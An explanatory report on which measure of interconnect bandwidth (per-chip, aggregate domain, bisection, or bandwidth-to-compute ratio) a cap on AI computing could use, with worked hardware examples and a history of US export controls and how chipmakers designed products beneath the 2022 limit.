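# Which measure of interconnect bandwidth should a cap on AI computing use?

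## What is interconnect bandwidth, and why would anyone cap it?

Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data that computer chips can pass to one another each second. It matters for AI because no single chip can train a leading model in a useful time. As NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes, developers spread the work over tens or even hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI arithmetic. Those chips have to share results throughout training, so fast chips with slow links between them are poorly suited to it, though they may work well for other tasks.

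People who want to limit AI development have therefore considered restricting the links as well as the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that five would restrict bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives). But a restriction has to specify which bandwidth it covers, because the word can mean the speed of one cable, one chip, one rack or a whole building.

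### From one chip's memory to another's

Suppose one chip has calculated a block of numbers that a second chip in the same rack needs. The block starts in the first chip's own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Chips read their own memory very quickly, at 8.0 TB/s on Nvidia's B200 according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). Interconnect bandwidth covers only traffic that leaves the package, so it excludes these reads.

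Logic on the chip first wraps the block in packets that carry an address. Link circuits called SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) then turn the packets into a stream of bits on a few very fast connections, or lanes. Several lanes make up a port. The signal travels down a copper cable to a switch, which reads the address and forwards the data through another port. A second cable carries it to the second chip, where matching circuits reverse the process and the numbers go into memory.

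*scale up fabrics* (2025), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, estimates the delay at each step for UALink, an open standard for such links. Packaging the data takes about 25 nanoseconds, the link circuits between chip and switch 150, five metres of copper 23 and the switch 75. The second half of the trip repeats every delay except the switch's, for a total of roughly 471 nanoseconds. The link circuits account for almost two thirds of that and the cables for under a tenth. This delay, called latency, is separate from bandwidth, which is how many bytes follow per second once the first has arrived. For the very large blocks of data that training moves, bandwidth usually matters more.

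The two chips in this example belong to one scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest links in the system. A chip can typically read and write the memory of another chip in its domain almost as if it were its own. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack is a domain of 72 GPUs, each with 3.6 TB/s of two-way bandwidth, for a total of about 260 TB/s. Domains have grown faster than the bandwidth of each chip. Between its Hopper and Blackwell generations, NVIDIA doubled the bandwidth of each GPU and enlarged the domain from 8 GPUs to 72, so total bandwidth across the domain increased eighteenfold.

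Data going to a chip outside the domain takes a slower route, through a network card and onto the scale-out network, which usually runs on Ethernet or InfiniBand. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* describes an Nvidia H100 cluster in which each GPU has 450 GB/s one-way to the other seven in its server. The whole server has 400 GB/s one-way to the rest of the cluster, or 50 GB/s per GPU, a ninefold drop. The drop is steeper for Google's TPU v5p chips. Up to 8,960 of them share a domain, and each has about 540 GB/s one-way within the domain and about 6.25 GB/s one-way outside it, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

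A cluster's topology is the pattern in which its chips and switches connect. In Nvidia's rack, every GPU reaches every other through a switch at the same speed. Google wires each TPU directly to its neighbours along three axes, so data for a distant chip passes through other chips on the way. Large H100 clusters use a tree, in which "leaf" switches join 32 servers into a group of 256 GPUs and "spine" switches join four such groups. *Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters* (Vallis, 2025) lists eight named patterns in data centres, including the tapered fat tree, which has less capacity near the top than at the bottom. Two clusters with identical chips and ports can therefore differ a good deal in how fast one half can send data to the other.

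### Bits, bytes and directions

Network engineers count in bits and chip designers mostly in bytes, which are eight times larger. A network port sold as 400 gigabits per second can send 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and receive 50 GB/s at the same time, so its two-way bandwidth is 100 GB/s, or 800 gigabits per second. The same port's bandwidth can therefore be correctly given as 50, 100, 400 or 800, depending on the unit and whether the figure is one-way or two-way.

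The confusion catches specialists too. The author of ML Engineering's *Inter-node and Intra-Node Networking Hardware* (2024), a practitioner's handbook, tested a server of Nvidia A100 chips with an advertised 600 GB/s and measured only 235, about 40% of what the specification seemed to promise. The advertised figure turned out to be two-way and the test one-way. Against the correct 300 GB/s one-way, the server was reaching a healthy 80%. (The handbook prints the measured figure in gigabits, where the arithmetic only works in gigabytes.)

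### Why training needs the links and serving mostly does not

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute a small correction, called a gradient, for every parameter. Each chip processes only its share of the batch, so the chips must combine their gradients before they update the model and begin the next step. They do this through a collective operation, which is a coordinated exchange among many chips. They usually use all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all the chips and gives each chip the total.

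ML Engineering calculates how long it takes chips to exchange gradients. A small model of 2 billion parameters, at four bytes per gradient, produces 8 GB of gradients per step. The sums have to travel back as well, so the chips exchange about 16 GB, which takes 0.053 seconds at the A100's one-way bandwidth of 300 GB/s. For a model of 80 billion parameters, sending the gradients just once moves 320 GB, which takes 12.8 seconds at a one-way bandwidth of 25 GB/s and 1.6 seconds at 200 GB/s. A training step itself may last only seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts it at 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Over the slower connection, chips could therefore spend more time waiting than calculating.

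Engineers keep much of this traffic from slowing training by sending the gradients of one layer of the model while the chips calculate those of the next. This works until communication takes longer than computation. Beyond that point the job is "communication bound" and scales badly, as Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* explains. Adding chips brings that point closer, because each chip has less computation to overlap with communication. A cap that only removes spare bandwidth may therefore not slow training, while a somewhat lower cap could slow it severely.

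How much data moves, and between which chips, depends on how developers divide the work. There are four common methods, and large training runs combine several of them.

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a copy of the model and a different part of the batch, and the copies combine gradients at every step. In a "fully sharded" variant each chip stores only a slice of the model and fetches the rest when it needs it.
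- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer. Chips have to swap intermediate results, called activations, within every layer, and the calculation often cannot continue until they arrive.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which route each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The sub-networks sit on different chips, so tokens travel out to them and back in an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip sends to every other.
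- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips and passes activations down the line. It needs comparatively little bandwidth.

Tensor parallelism needs so much communication that, according to How To Scale Your Model, it becomes communication bound somewhere between 8 and 16 chips for most models on TPUs. Developers therefore keep it on the fast links inside the scale-up domain and tend to use data parallelism across the slower network. A cap on the fast links would constrain a different part of the same training run than a cap on the slower network.

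Serving a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires almost no data to pass between copies of the model. An operator runs many copies, and answering one user's question changes nothing in the copy that answers another's. Only text needs to go in and out, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that text takes less than a millionth of the bandwidth that uncompressed gradients do.

Within a single copy of a model, however, inference can need a lot of bandwidth. Llama 3.1 405B at its usual 16-bit precision does not fit on a server with eight H100s, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that efficient serving may require groups of around 128 chips. Mixture-of-experts models need the all-to-all exchange for inference as well as training, and NVIDIA warns that a slow network can cancel the benefit of spreading the experts across chips. Fast links inside a group are therefore useful for both training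 and inference, but the two differ sharply in how much traffic they send between groups.

### What a bandwidth number could do in a rule

One use of a bandwidth cap is to decide which chips a company may sell, and to whom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that US export controls already define restricted chips by performance thresholds. An export official has to judge a chip before anyone has installed it, so the cap must apply to a property of the chip itself. That suggests using either per-chip bandwidth, meaning all the data a chip package can exchange per second with anything except its own memory, or the ratio of that bandwidth to the chip's arithmetic speed. Neither measure limits how many chips the buyer later connects.

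A rule might instead use bandwidth to decide which clusters an operator must report. Ansari gives the example of a US executive order, since revoked, whose reporting threshold combined 10^20 operations per second with networking of 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s one-way, on the usual labelling). Arithmetic speed measures the cluster's size, and bandwidth helps to determine whether the chips form one cluster at all. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban concentrations of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so someone would also have to decide when chips in neighbouring rooms count as a single concentration. A reporting threshold can be rough, since an operator who crosses it needlessly loses only some time on paperwork.

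A cap meant to limit how large a machine anyone may build needs a measure that describes a whole system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses two designs for such a limit. In the "fixed set", a manufacturer locks chips into a pod, a declared group with fast links inside and very restricted links to the outside. The other is an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them, which a regulator could raise for an authorised operator. One way to enforce the adjustable cap would be to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and ration the keys. Candidate measures of a whole system include aggregate domain bandwidth, which adds up the bandwidth of every chip in a scale-up domain, and bisection bandwidth, which is the smallest capacity across any cut that divides the network into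 equal halves.

Finally, an operator could use low bandwidth as evidence that a site is not training. Scher and Thiergart propose pods with enough outside bandwidth for text but far too little for gradients, and networking equipment with a physical switch between a slow setting and a fast one. Inspectors and security cameras could check the setting without seeing the operator's code, data or model. The relevant measure is boundary bandwidth, the total across all links that leave the pod. One advantage is that operators could fit the equipment to chips they already own, but a country that left the agreement could remove it just as easily.

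The best measure may well depend on what the cap is for. Boundary bandwidth has no meaning for a chip that hasn't been installed, and a per-chip figure is weak evidence of what a data centre full of those chips is doing.

### Three tests for a unit

Any candidate measure should first track training capability, meaning that systems with similar chips and similar scores should train at similar speeds. NVIDIA argues that link rates, switch capacity and headline bandwidth per device "aren't sufficient" to compare systems, because latency and software also affect what a machine delivers. NVIDIA sells complete systems and so has an interest in saying this, but part of its argument follows from how the hardware works. Some of its switches add up gradients as they pass through, so chips move less data for the same result. Two networks with equal bandwidth can therefore finish an all-reduce at different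 times.

The second test is whether vendors report the quantity comparably. ML Engineering complains that some vendors leave out the direction and that vendors almost always prefer the doubled, two-way figure. Rates also differ in how much overhead they include. A UALink lane signals at 212.5 gigabits per second to carry 200 (25 GB/s one-way), and addresses and error checks use part of that 200. For Broadcom's rival Scale-Up Ethernet, APNIC calculates that useful data makes up 81% of the traffic when 256-byte transfers are sent one at a time and about 91% when five are sent together. A rule would have to specify which of these rates it uses.

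The last test is whether an outsider can measure the quantity without proprietary wiring details, since operators guard their network designs. According to O'Gara and colleagues, network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them, and a server's main processor may have no information about the wider topology. Cluster management software covers the whole network, but it is unclear whether a regulator could rely on it if the owner wanted to tamper with it. H100 chips already contain counters for the traffic on their links, but according to Ansari, these were designed for debugging and would be weak against a determined cheat. They also record how much data has moved, which may be much less than the links could carry. These problems are worst for bisection bandwidth, which depends on the wiring of the entire network, and milder for quantities that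 an inspector can check at a single chip or at the edge of a pod.

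## How is each candidate quantity calculated?

All four calculations start from the speed of a chip's links, but some require more additional information than others.

| Quantity | Formula | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Per-chip bandwidth (one-way) | lanes × bits per second per lane × usable fraction ÷ 8 | The chip's specification |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth | number of chips × per-chip bandwidth | The specification, a chip count and a boundary for the domain |
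| Bisection bandwidth | the smallest capacity between two equal groups of chips, over every way of forming the groups | A full map of the links and switches, with the capacity of each |
| Bandwidth-to-compute ratio | bandwidth ÷ peak arithmetic rate | The specification and a choice of number format |

### Per-chip bandwidth

For example, Nvidia lists 18 links per Blackwell GPU. Lockwood reports in online notes on NVLink that each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction, or 50 GB/s. The one-way total is therefore 900 GB/s per GPU, which Nvidia publishes as 1,800 GB/s two-way.

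Multiplying the number of links by the rate per link gives the wrong total if the two figures come from different ways of counting. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Lockwood lists 36 connections per GPU and 800 gigabits per second each way per link. Multiplying those gives 7.2 TB/s two-way, twice the total Lockwood lists on the same page. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes 36 links of 400 gigabits per second, which gives the correct total. A rule based on lanes or links would therefore have to define both terms.

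"Signalling rate" in the formula must be in bits per second, not pulses per second, because some links send two bits with every pulse. Lockwood's *PCIe Gen6* gives the example of PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. The sixth generation, PCIe Gen6, has a nominal rate of 64 billion transfers per second, but the wire makes 32 billion, each carrying two bits.

The last term in the formula, the usable fraction, depends on how many layers of overhead the calculation subtracts. In the UALink standard, for example, four lanes signal at 212.5 gigabits per second each, or 106.25 GB/s one-way in total. Error-correcting codes reduce this to 100 GB/s, which Kalyanasundharam (2025), in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*, gives as the maximum. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification Webinar* (2025) also subtracts headers and checksums, which fill 12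 bytes of every 640, leaving about 98 GB/s. The chips must also send addresses and acknowledgements along with the data. In Kalyanasundharam's example of large, well-packed writes, 20 of every 21 units carry data, which leaves about 93.5 GB/s.

So the same four lanes can have a one-way bandwidth of 106, 100, 98 or 93.5 GB/s, a spread of 12%. Other links lose different amounts. An older version of PCIe adds only two bits to every 128, according to Intel's *AN 690* (2017), though packet headers take more. Lockwood calculates that the one-way bandwidth of a 16-lane PCIe Gen6 connection falls from 128 GB/s to about 118 GB/s.

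### Aggregate domain bandwidth

Ten chips with 1 TB/s each and a hundred chips with 0.1 TB/s each both have an aggregate bandwidth of 10 TB/s, so this measure can't distinguish a few fast chips from many slow ones.

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google chip with six links of 50 GB/s one-way, or 300 GB/s in total. Nvidia's Rubin has 1.5 TB/s one-way, as much as five of the Google chips. A rack of 72 Rubins and a group of 360 TPU v4s would have the same aggregate bandwidth, 108 TB/s one-way, but the rack's peak arithmetic rate at 16-bit precision is almost three times that of the TPU group.

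A two-way aggregate also overstates how much data can move, because it counts each byte once when it leaves one chip and again when it arrives at another. When all 72 Rubin chips send at full speed, 108 TB of data cross the rack each second, but the two-way figure is 216 TB/s.

### Bisection bandwidth

Bisection bandwidth is calculated by adding up the capacity of everything that connects one half of the chips to the other, for every way of dividing the chips in half, and taking the smallest total. *Bisection (Band)Width of Product Networks with Application to Data Centers* (Arjona Aroca and Fernández Anta, 2012) uses "bisection width" for the number of links between the halves that give this smallest total. If the links connect chips directly and all have the same capacity, the bandwidth is the width multiplied by that capacity. If there are switches, their capacity counts as well.

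Eight chips have only 35 equal splits, but 72 chips have more than 10^20, too many to check one at a time. *Network Throughput Optimization via Error Correcting Codes* (Tomic, 2013) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks in general, so the work can grow extremely fast with size. *Slim Fly* (Besta and Hoefler, 2014) gives formulas for several regular designs, which avoid this search. With N endpoints, a full fat tree has a bisection of N/2 links, while a dragonfly, which joins tightly wired groups with fewer long cables, has about N/4.

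If 4,096 chips each have six links that carry *w* bytes per second one-way, each chip can send 6*w* bytes per second, and all of them together can send 4,096 × 6*w* = 24,576*w*. Neither number depends on what the links connect to.

Suppose first that the links form a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips. Each chip connects to its two neighbours along each of three axes, and the chips on one face of the cube connect to those on the opposite face. The narrowest equal cut runs between the eighth and ninth layers, where it crosses 16 × 16 = 256 links. It also crosses the 256 links that wrap around from the last layer to the first, so the bisection is 512 links, or 512*w* one-way.

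Now suppose the same chips plug into a non-blocking switch fabric, which lets every chip send at full speed to any partner at the same time. Each of the 2,048 chips in one half can send its full 6*w* to the other half, so the one-way bisection bandwidth is 2,048 × 6*w* = 12,288*w*, or 24 times the torus's.

A more extreme example is a deliberately bad design that connects the chips in one long ring, with three links between each pair of neighbours. Cutting the ring into equal halves means breaking it in only two places, so the cut crosses six links.

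| Wiring of the 4,096 chips | Per-chip, one-way | Aggregate, one-way | Bisection, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, three links to each neighbour | 6*w* | 24,576*w* | 6*w* |
| 16 × 16 × 16 torus | 6*w* | 24,576*w* | 512*w* |
| Non-blocking switch fabric | 6*w* | 24,576*w* | 12,288*w* |

A cap on per-chip or aggregate bandwidth would treat all three machines alike.

The largest TPU v4 system is a torus of exactly this shape. With *w* at 50 GB/s, its one-way aggregate is about 1,229 TB/s and its one-way bisection is 25.6 TB/s. According to *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026), Google's chips up to the TPU 8t still use tori and twisted tori, with up to 8,192 chips. The non-blocking fabric is more hypothetical at this size. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that a full fat tree for 4,096 chips would take 568 InfiniBand switches, but they appear to assume a single 25 GB/s one-way port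 per chip instead of six 50 GB/s links.

The gap in bisection bandwidth between the two designs widens as the machine grows. The non-blocking fabric has 1.5*k* times the bisection bandwidth of a cubic torus with *k* chips along each side, which is 6 times at 64 chips and 24 times at 4,096. A cubic torus with eight times as many chips has eight times the aggregate bandwidth but only four times the bisection bandwidth.

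Published formulas need careful reading before they go into a rule. Arjona Aroca and Fernández Anta's formula also gives 512 links for the smallest cut, but their bandwidth figure counts both directions and so comes to 1,024*w*. Besta and Hoefler print the torus formula as 2N/k′ and, in their list of symbols, define k′ as the number of channels from one router to others. That number is six here, which would give 1,365 links. The formula gives 512 only if k′ is the number of chips along each side, which is 16.

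### A worked example on Nvidia's rack

NVIDIA's specification table for the Vera Rubin NVL72 lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, although its NVLink page gives a preliminary figure of 3.6 TB/s. The table doesn't specify whether its figure covers one direction or both. Since NVIDIA describes NVLink bandwidth elsewhere as bidirectional, the 3 TB/s is probably the two-way total, which means 1.5 TB/s one-way.

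The aggregate is 72 × 3 = 216 TB/s two-way, which matches the total in the table. The bisection calculation divides the rack into two groups of 36 GPUs. If the fabric is non-blocking, one group can send 36 × 1.5 = 54 TB/s one-way to the other.

The evidence that the fabric is non-blocking is mainly NVIDIA's own statement, but the published design is consistent with it. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, by NVIDIA's director of technical marketing, Aubrey, describes 36 switches that connect any GPU to any other in a single hop. Data never has to pass from one switch to another, so there are no links between switches to become a bottleneck. The switch trays also have a combined capacity of 260 TB/s, which is enough for all 72 GPUs even at the higher figure of 3.6 TB/s each.

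In any non-blocking fabric, the one-way bisection is exactly half the one-way aggregate, so calculating it for an NVL72 gives no information beyond the aggregate. The extra calculation is useful only when machines have different wiring. The 4,096-chip TPU v4 system has more than 11 times the NVL72's aggregate but less than half its bisection, so the two measures rank the machines in opposite order.

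### Bandwidth-to-compute ratio

The ratio divides bandwidth by the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second at its peak. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so each chip has several peaks. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 4 × 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 for 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 for 4-bit. With one-way bandwidth of 1.5 TB/s, the ratio is 375 bytes per million operations at 16 bits, 86 at 8 bits and 43 at 4 bits. The choice of peak therefore changes the ratio almost ninefold for the same links.

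The 4-bit figure is for training. For 4-bit inference, NVIDIA gives a higher peak of 50 × 10^15, which it labels "sparse", a term for arithmetic that skips zeros. Using that peak would lower the ratio again, to 30.

Different chips gain different amounts from shorter numbers. The table compares Rubin with two chips that went into service in 2020, whose specifications come from Jouppi and colleagues.

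| Chip | Per-chip bandwidth, one-way | Ratio at 16 bits, one-way | Ratio at 8 bits, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 300 GB/s | 1,091 bytes per million operations | 1,091 |
| Nvidia A100 | 300 GB/s | 962 | 481 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,500 GB/s | 375 | 86 |

The TPU v4 and the A100 have equal bandwidth and fairly similar ratios at 16 bits. At 8 bits the TPU's ratio is more than double the A100's, because the A100 computes twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and the TPU v4 doesn't. Rubin has five times the bandwidth of either and by far the lowest ratio. A tightening cap on per-chip bandwidth would therefore restrict Rubin first, whereas a tightening cap on the ratio alone would restrict the two chips from 2020 first. Because the ratio describes how a chip balances communication and arithmetic, a cap on it would have to be combined with some limit on size to restrain powerful machines.

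The peak rate also depends on clock speed. The A100's rate of 312 × 10^12 operations per second is calculated for a clock speed of 1,410 MHz. Jouppi and colleagues found that the clock speed averaged 1,280 MHz while the chip trained a language model, because Nvidia's software was limiting its power use. At that speed the 16-bit ratio would be about 1,060 rather than 962.

The ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic for a whole system depends on which bandwidth is used. Aggregate bandwidth divided by total arithmetic equals the single-chip ratio, because the number of chips cancels out. Bisection bandwidth divided by total arithmetic gives a different ratio. For the NVL72, it is 54 TB/s one-way divided by 288 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, or 188 bytes per million operations. For the 4,096-chip TPU v4 system, it is 23 bytes per million operations, much lower than for the NVL72, even though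 the TPU has the higher ratio per chip.

### What a drafter has to decide

Before a law can use any of these quantities, its drafters have to settle several details of the calculation. Some of these details change the result more than a new generation of chips does.

- The rule has to choose between one-way and two-way bandwidth. The choice doubles or halves all four quantities, and it has to be the same in the limit, the definition and the test method.

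- It also has to choose a raw or usable rate. The rate after error correction, 25 GB/s one-way for a UALink lane, is probably the most practical, because later deductions depend on the size of the messages that software sends. UALink lanes can also run at half speed, so the rule should say whether it means the highest rate the hardware supports or the rate in use.

- Some of a chip's links go to processors and network cards instead of other AI chips. Aubrey lists 1.8 TB/s two-way between Rubin and its host processor, plus 0.256 TB/s over PCIe. With NVLink at 3 TB/s, that makes about 5.1 TB/s two-way. But in NVIDIA's table the rack's total for host links works out at only 0.9 TB/s per GPU, which would make it 4.2. A definition of per-chip bandwidth that covers everything except the chip's own memory has to include these links, so the 3 TB/s figure is really a figure for NVLink alone. Adding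 the network card's bandwidth as well could count the same data twice, since the card is a separate chip and its traffic reaches the GPU over one of the other links.

- "Chip" can mean a package or a die, which is a single piece of silicon. A Rubin package contains two compute dies, and according to SemiAnalysis the NVLink circuits are on a separate, smaller chiplet. Dividing the package's 3 TB/s between the compute dies would give each 1.5 TB/s two-way. Yet a strict count by die could assign all of it to the chiplet and then add the traffic between dies inside the package. Lockwood refers to a Vera Rubin "NVL144", a number that matches the compute dies in a rack of 72 packages. Counting by package is simpler, though it leaves out whatever passes between dies inside. Aggregate and bisection bandwidth stay the same either way, provided the calculation includes only links that leave the package.

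- Aggregate and bisection bandwidth both need a boundary for the domain, and software can move it. A UALink pod holds up to 1,024 chips, but Kalyanasundharam explains that its switches can divide it into "virtual pods" whose chips cannot communicate with those in other virtual pods. An operator could split a full pod into 16 equal parts and cut the aggregate of each domain to a sixteenth without unplugging a cable. If the rule counts only the current settings, the operator could reverse the split after an inspection. It would be safer to count every chip that the installed switches are able to connect.

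- Bisection has a similar problem, because some operators can change the wiring itself. In Google's machines, tiny mirrors redirect beams of light between racks, and Jouppi and colleagues report that they switch in milliseconds. Users choose a shape for each job. For 512 chips, a cube of 8 × 8 × 8 has a bisection of 128 links, while a long block of 4 × 4 × 32 has only 32. The rule would need to say whether it limits the current arrangement or the best one that the equipment allows, and the second is harder to calculate because someone has to search through the possible arrangements.

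- For the ratio, the rule has to fix a number format, a clock speed and whether sparse arithmetic counts. It also needs a way to deal with new formats. If the rule uses whichever format is fastest, a designer can lower the ratio by adding a faster 4-bit mode and leaving the links alone. A fixed 16-bit format avoids that, but it would ignore most of the arithmetic that a chip like Rubin can do.

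## Which of these quantities have laws used, and what happened?

Governments have legally limited bandwidth several times, mostly through US export controls. They have limited the speed of a single link, the total for a whole chip, and the speed of a chip's memory. A US president also once used network speed to define which machines form one cluster. The only interconnect limit that clearly changed the design of AI chips lasted about a year.

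### A speed limit for each link

The US Commerce Control List sets out goods that may need an export licence. Its entry 4A003.g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections of more than 2.0 GB/s one-way per link. The entry remains in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It predates the current interest in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, already had an item with the same number in its *Commerce Control List* (2008).

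Other governments use the same limit because much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security has revised entry 4A003 to carry out Wassenaar decisions, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4* has nearly the same wording as that entry.

The entry specifies a direction, but it applies the limit to each link separately and does not limit the number of links. A chip with 225 links of 2.0 GB/s one-way would match the H100's 450 GB/s one-way without any link exceeding the limit.

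In a note, it also excludes passive equipment, "network access controllers", "communication channel controllers", and internal connections such as backplanes and buses. That probably exempts most network cards and cables, and much of the wiring inside a rack. Under Hong Kong's list, exporters must also check equipment for local networks against a separate telecommunications category.

The link limit is also out of date. Hong Kong's annotations date its link limit to 2010, but they show four later amendments to the performance limit for whole computers. One NVLink connection on a Blackwell GPU carries 50 GB/s one-way, 25 times the link limit. Other limits in the US list look even older. One covers equipment that connects computers at more than 80 MB/s, with no direction given. Another covers microprocessors with several ports for direct connection to one another at 2.5 MB/s, which is 1/20,000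 of the speed of a single Blackwell link.

The same part of the list contains a more useful precedent for deciding where one computer ends and the next begins. Officials rate a computer by adding up the 64-bit arithmetic of its processors. According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, they must count processors together if these are specially designed for combination, run at the same time and share memory. Processors share memory if any of them can reach any memory location using hardware alone. Officials don't count processors together if only a local network joins them. This is close to the distinction between a scale-up domain and a scale-out network, although the law uses it to decide which processors' arithmetic to add up, not to measure bandwidth.

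### The 2022 limit on each chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule aimed at AI chips for China, created entry 3A090, which took effect on 21 October 2022. The entry measured bandwidth per chip and counted both directions. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the threshold as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 GB/s or more. The total excluded traffic to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power.

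A chip also had to reach a performance score of 4,800 for the rule to apply. The score multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. Because a chip had to reach both thresholds, a company could avoid the rule by reducing whichever quantity its customers would miss less.

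Some of the wording dealt with problems that any per-chip cap will have. The threshold counted "all inputs and outputs", which included the connection to the host processor as well as the links to other AI chips. It also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated rate, so a company couldn't comply by using software to disable links that a customer could turn back on.

Exporters still found the calculation unclear. In comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) published with its replies, one asked how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, and another asked about routers and switches. BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that they would not apply even to a router or switch that met the computer thresholds. The rule therefore limited the bandwidth of each chip but did little about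 the network a buyer might build around it.

BIS also created a lower limit of 150 GB/s two-way, in an entry numbered 3A991.p, with much lighter controls.

### How Nvidia and Intel designed beneath it

Nvidia had warned in August 2022 that an earlier set of US restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales in China at risk, Fortune (2023) reports. By November it was selling the A800 as a substitute for the A100. The A800's chip-to-chip rate was 400 GB/s, down from 600 GB/s on the A100, according to an Express Tribune report based on Reuters. Both figures count both directions. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second statement addresses the rule's clause about programmable chips.

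The A100's links to other GPUs alone reached the limit of 600 GB/s two-way. Its PCIe connection to the host adds about 64 GB/s, bringing the two-way total to about 664 GB/s. The A800's total is about 464 GB/s, well under the limit. Nvidia did not change the chip's arithmetic performance.

Nvidia did the same to the H100 to make the H800, but published figures for the H800's bandwidth differ. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* cites a Reuters report that bandwidth was cut by "about half" and concludes that around 300 GB/s remained. That seems to be half of the A100's 600 GB/s two-way, but the H100 started with 900 GB/s. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained models on H800s, has since put the chip's NVLink bandwidth at 400 GB/s two-way. Adding about 128 GB/s two-way for its newer host connection would bring the total to 528 GB/s, again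 under the limit.

The H800 therefore lost more than half of its NVLink bandwidth, while the A800 lost a third. As long as the company keeps designing chips to stay under a fixed limit, each new generation loses a larger share of its bandwidth.

Intel's Gaudi 2 was a harder case because it connects to other chips through ordinary Ethernet ports. The standard version has 24 ports, and Intel sold a version in China with 21. Each 100-gigabit port carries 12.5 GB/s one-way, or 25 GB/s two-way. The PCIe Gen 4 connection to the host adds about 64 GB/s two-way.

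| Active Ethernet ports | Ethernet, two-way | Ethernet plus host link, two-way | Under 600 GB/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s | No |
| 23 | 575 GB/s | 639 GB/s | No |
| 22 | 550 GB/s | 614 GB/s | No |
| 21 | 525 GB/s | 589 GB/s | Yes |

If the host link didn't count, 23 ports would have been legal. Intel's choice of 21 suggests that it counted the host link, as the words "all inputs and outputs" would require. This is an inference from the datasheets, not an explanation from Intel.

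The server's layout may also explain the figure of 21. In Intel's standard eight-chip server, each Gaudi 2 uses 21 ports to connect to its seven neighbours, three for each, and its other three ports lead out of the server. Removing those three would leave the links inside the server intact. Both explanations may be true, and together they show a limitation of a per-chip cap, which controls a chip's total bandwidth but lets the designer choose which links to give up.

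### Why BIS dropped interconnect in 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the test on 17 October 2023. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS announced that the new rule "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter for identifying restricted chips". BIS attributed the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security.

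In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained more specifically that it had learned other chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models to the chips it already controlled. It also wanted to stop buyers from combining a larger number of smaller chips into an equally powerful system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the interconnect speed parameter.

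One passage in the rule seems to contradict this. In its reply to the question about transfer rates, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. But the new thresholds in the same document include no transfer rate, which agrees with the press release. The reply may be a drafting error, or it may refer to the 150 GB/s two-way limit in the neighbouring entry, which BIS kept.

The new test uses two measures. The first is the old performance score, which BIS redefined more carefully and renamed "total processing performance". The second is "performance density", which is that score divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. An exporter needs a full licence for a data-centre chip that scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers slightly weaker chips, for which the exporter may need only to notify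 BIS 25 days before shipping.

Density is meant to catch a large chip that a company has divided into smaller ones. The A100 has about 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 6.04. Three chips, each with a third of the A100's performance and area, would each score 1,664 at the same density, and all three would need a licence. Four quarter-size chips would score only 1,248 each and would not need a licence, but using them would require more packages and more links between them.

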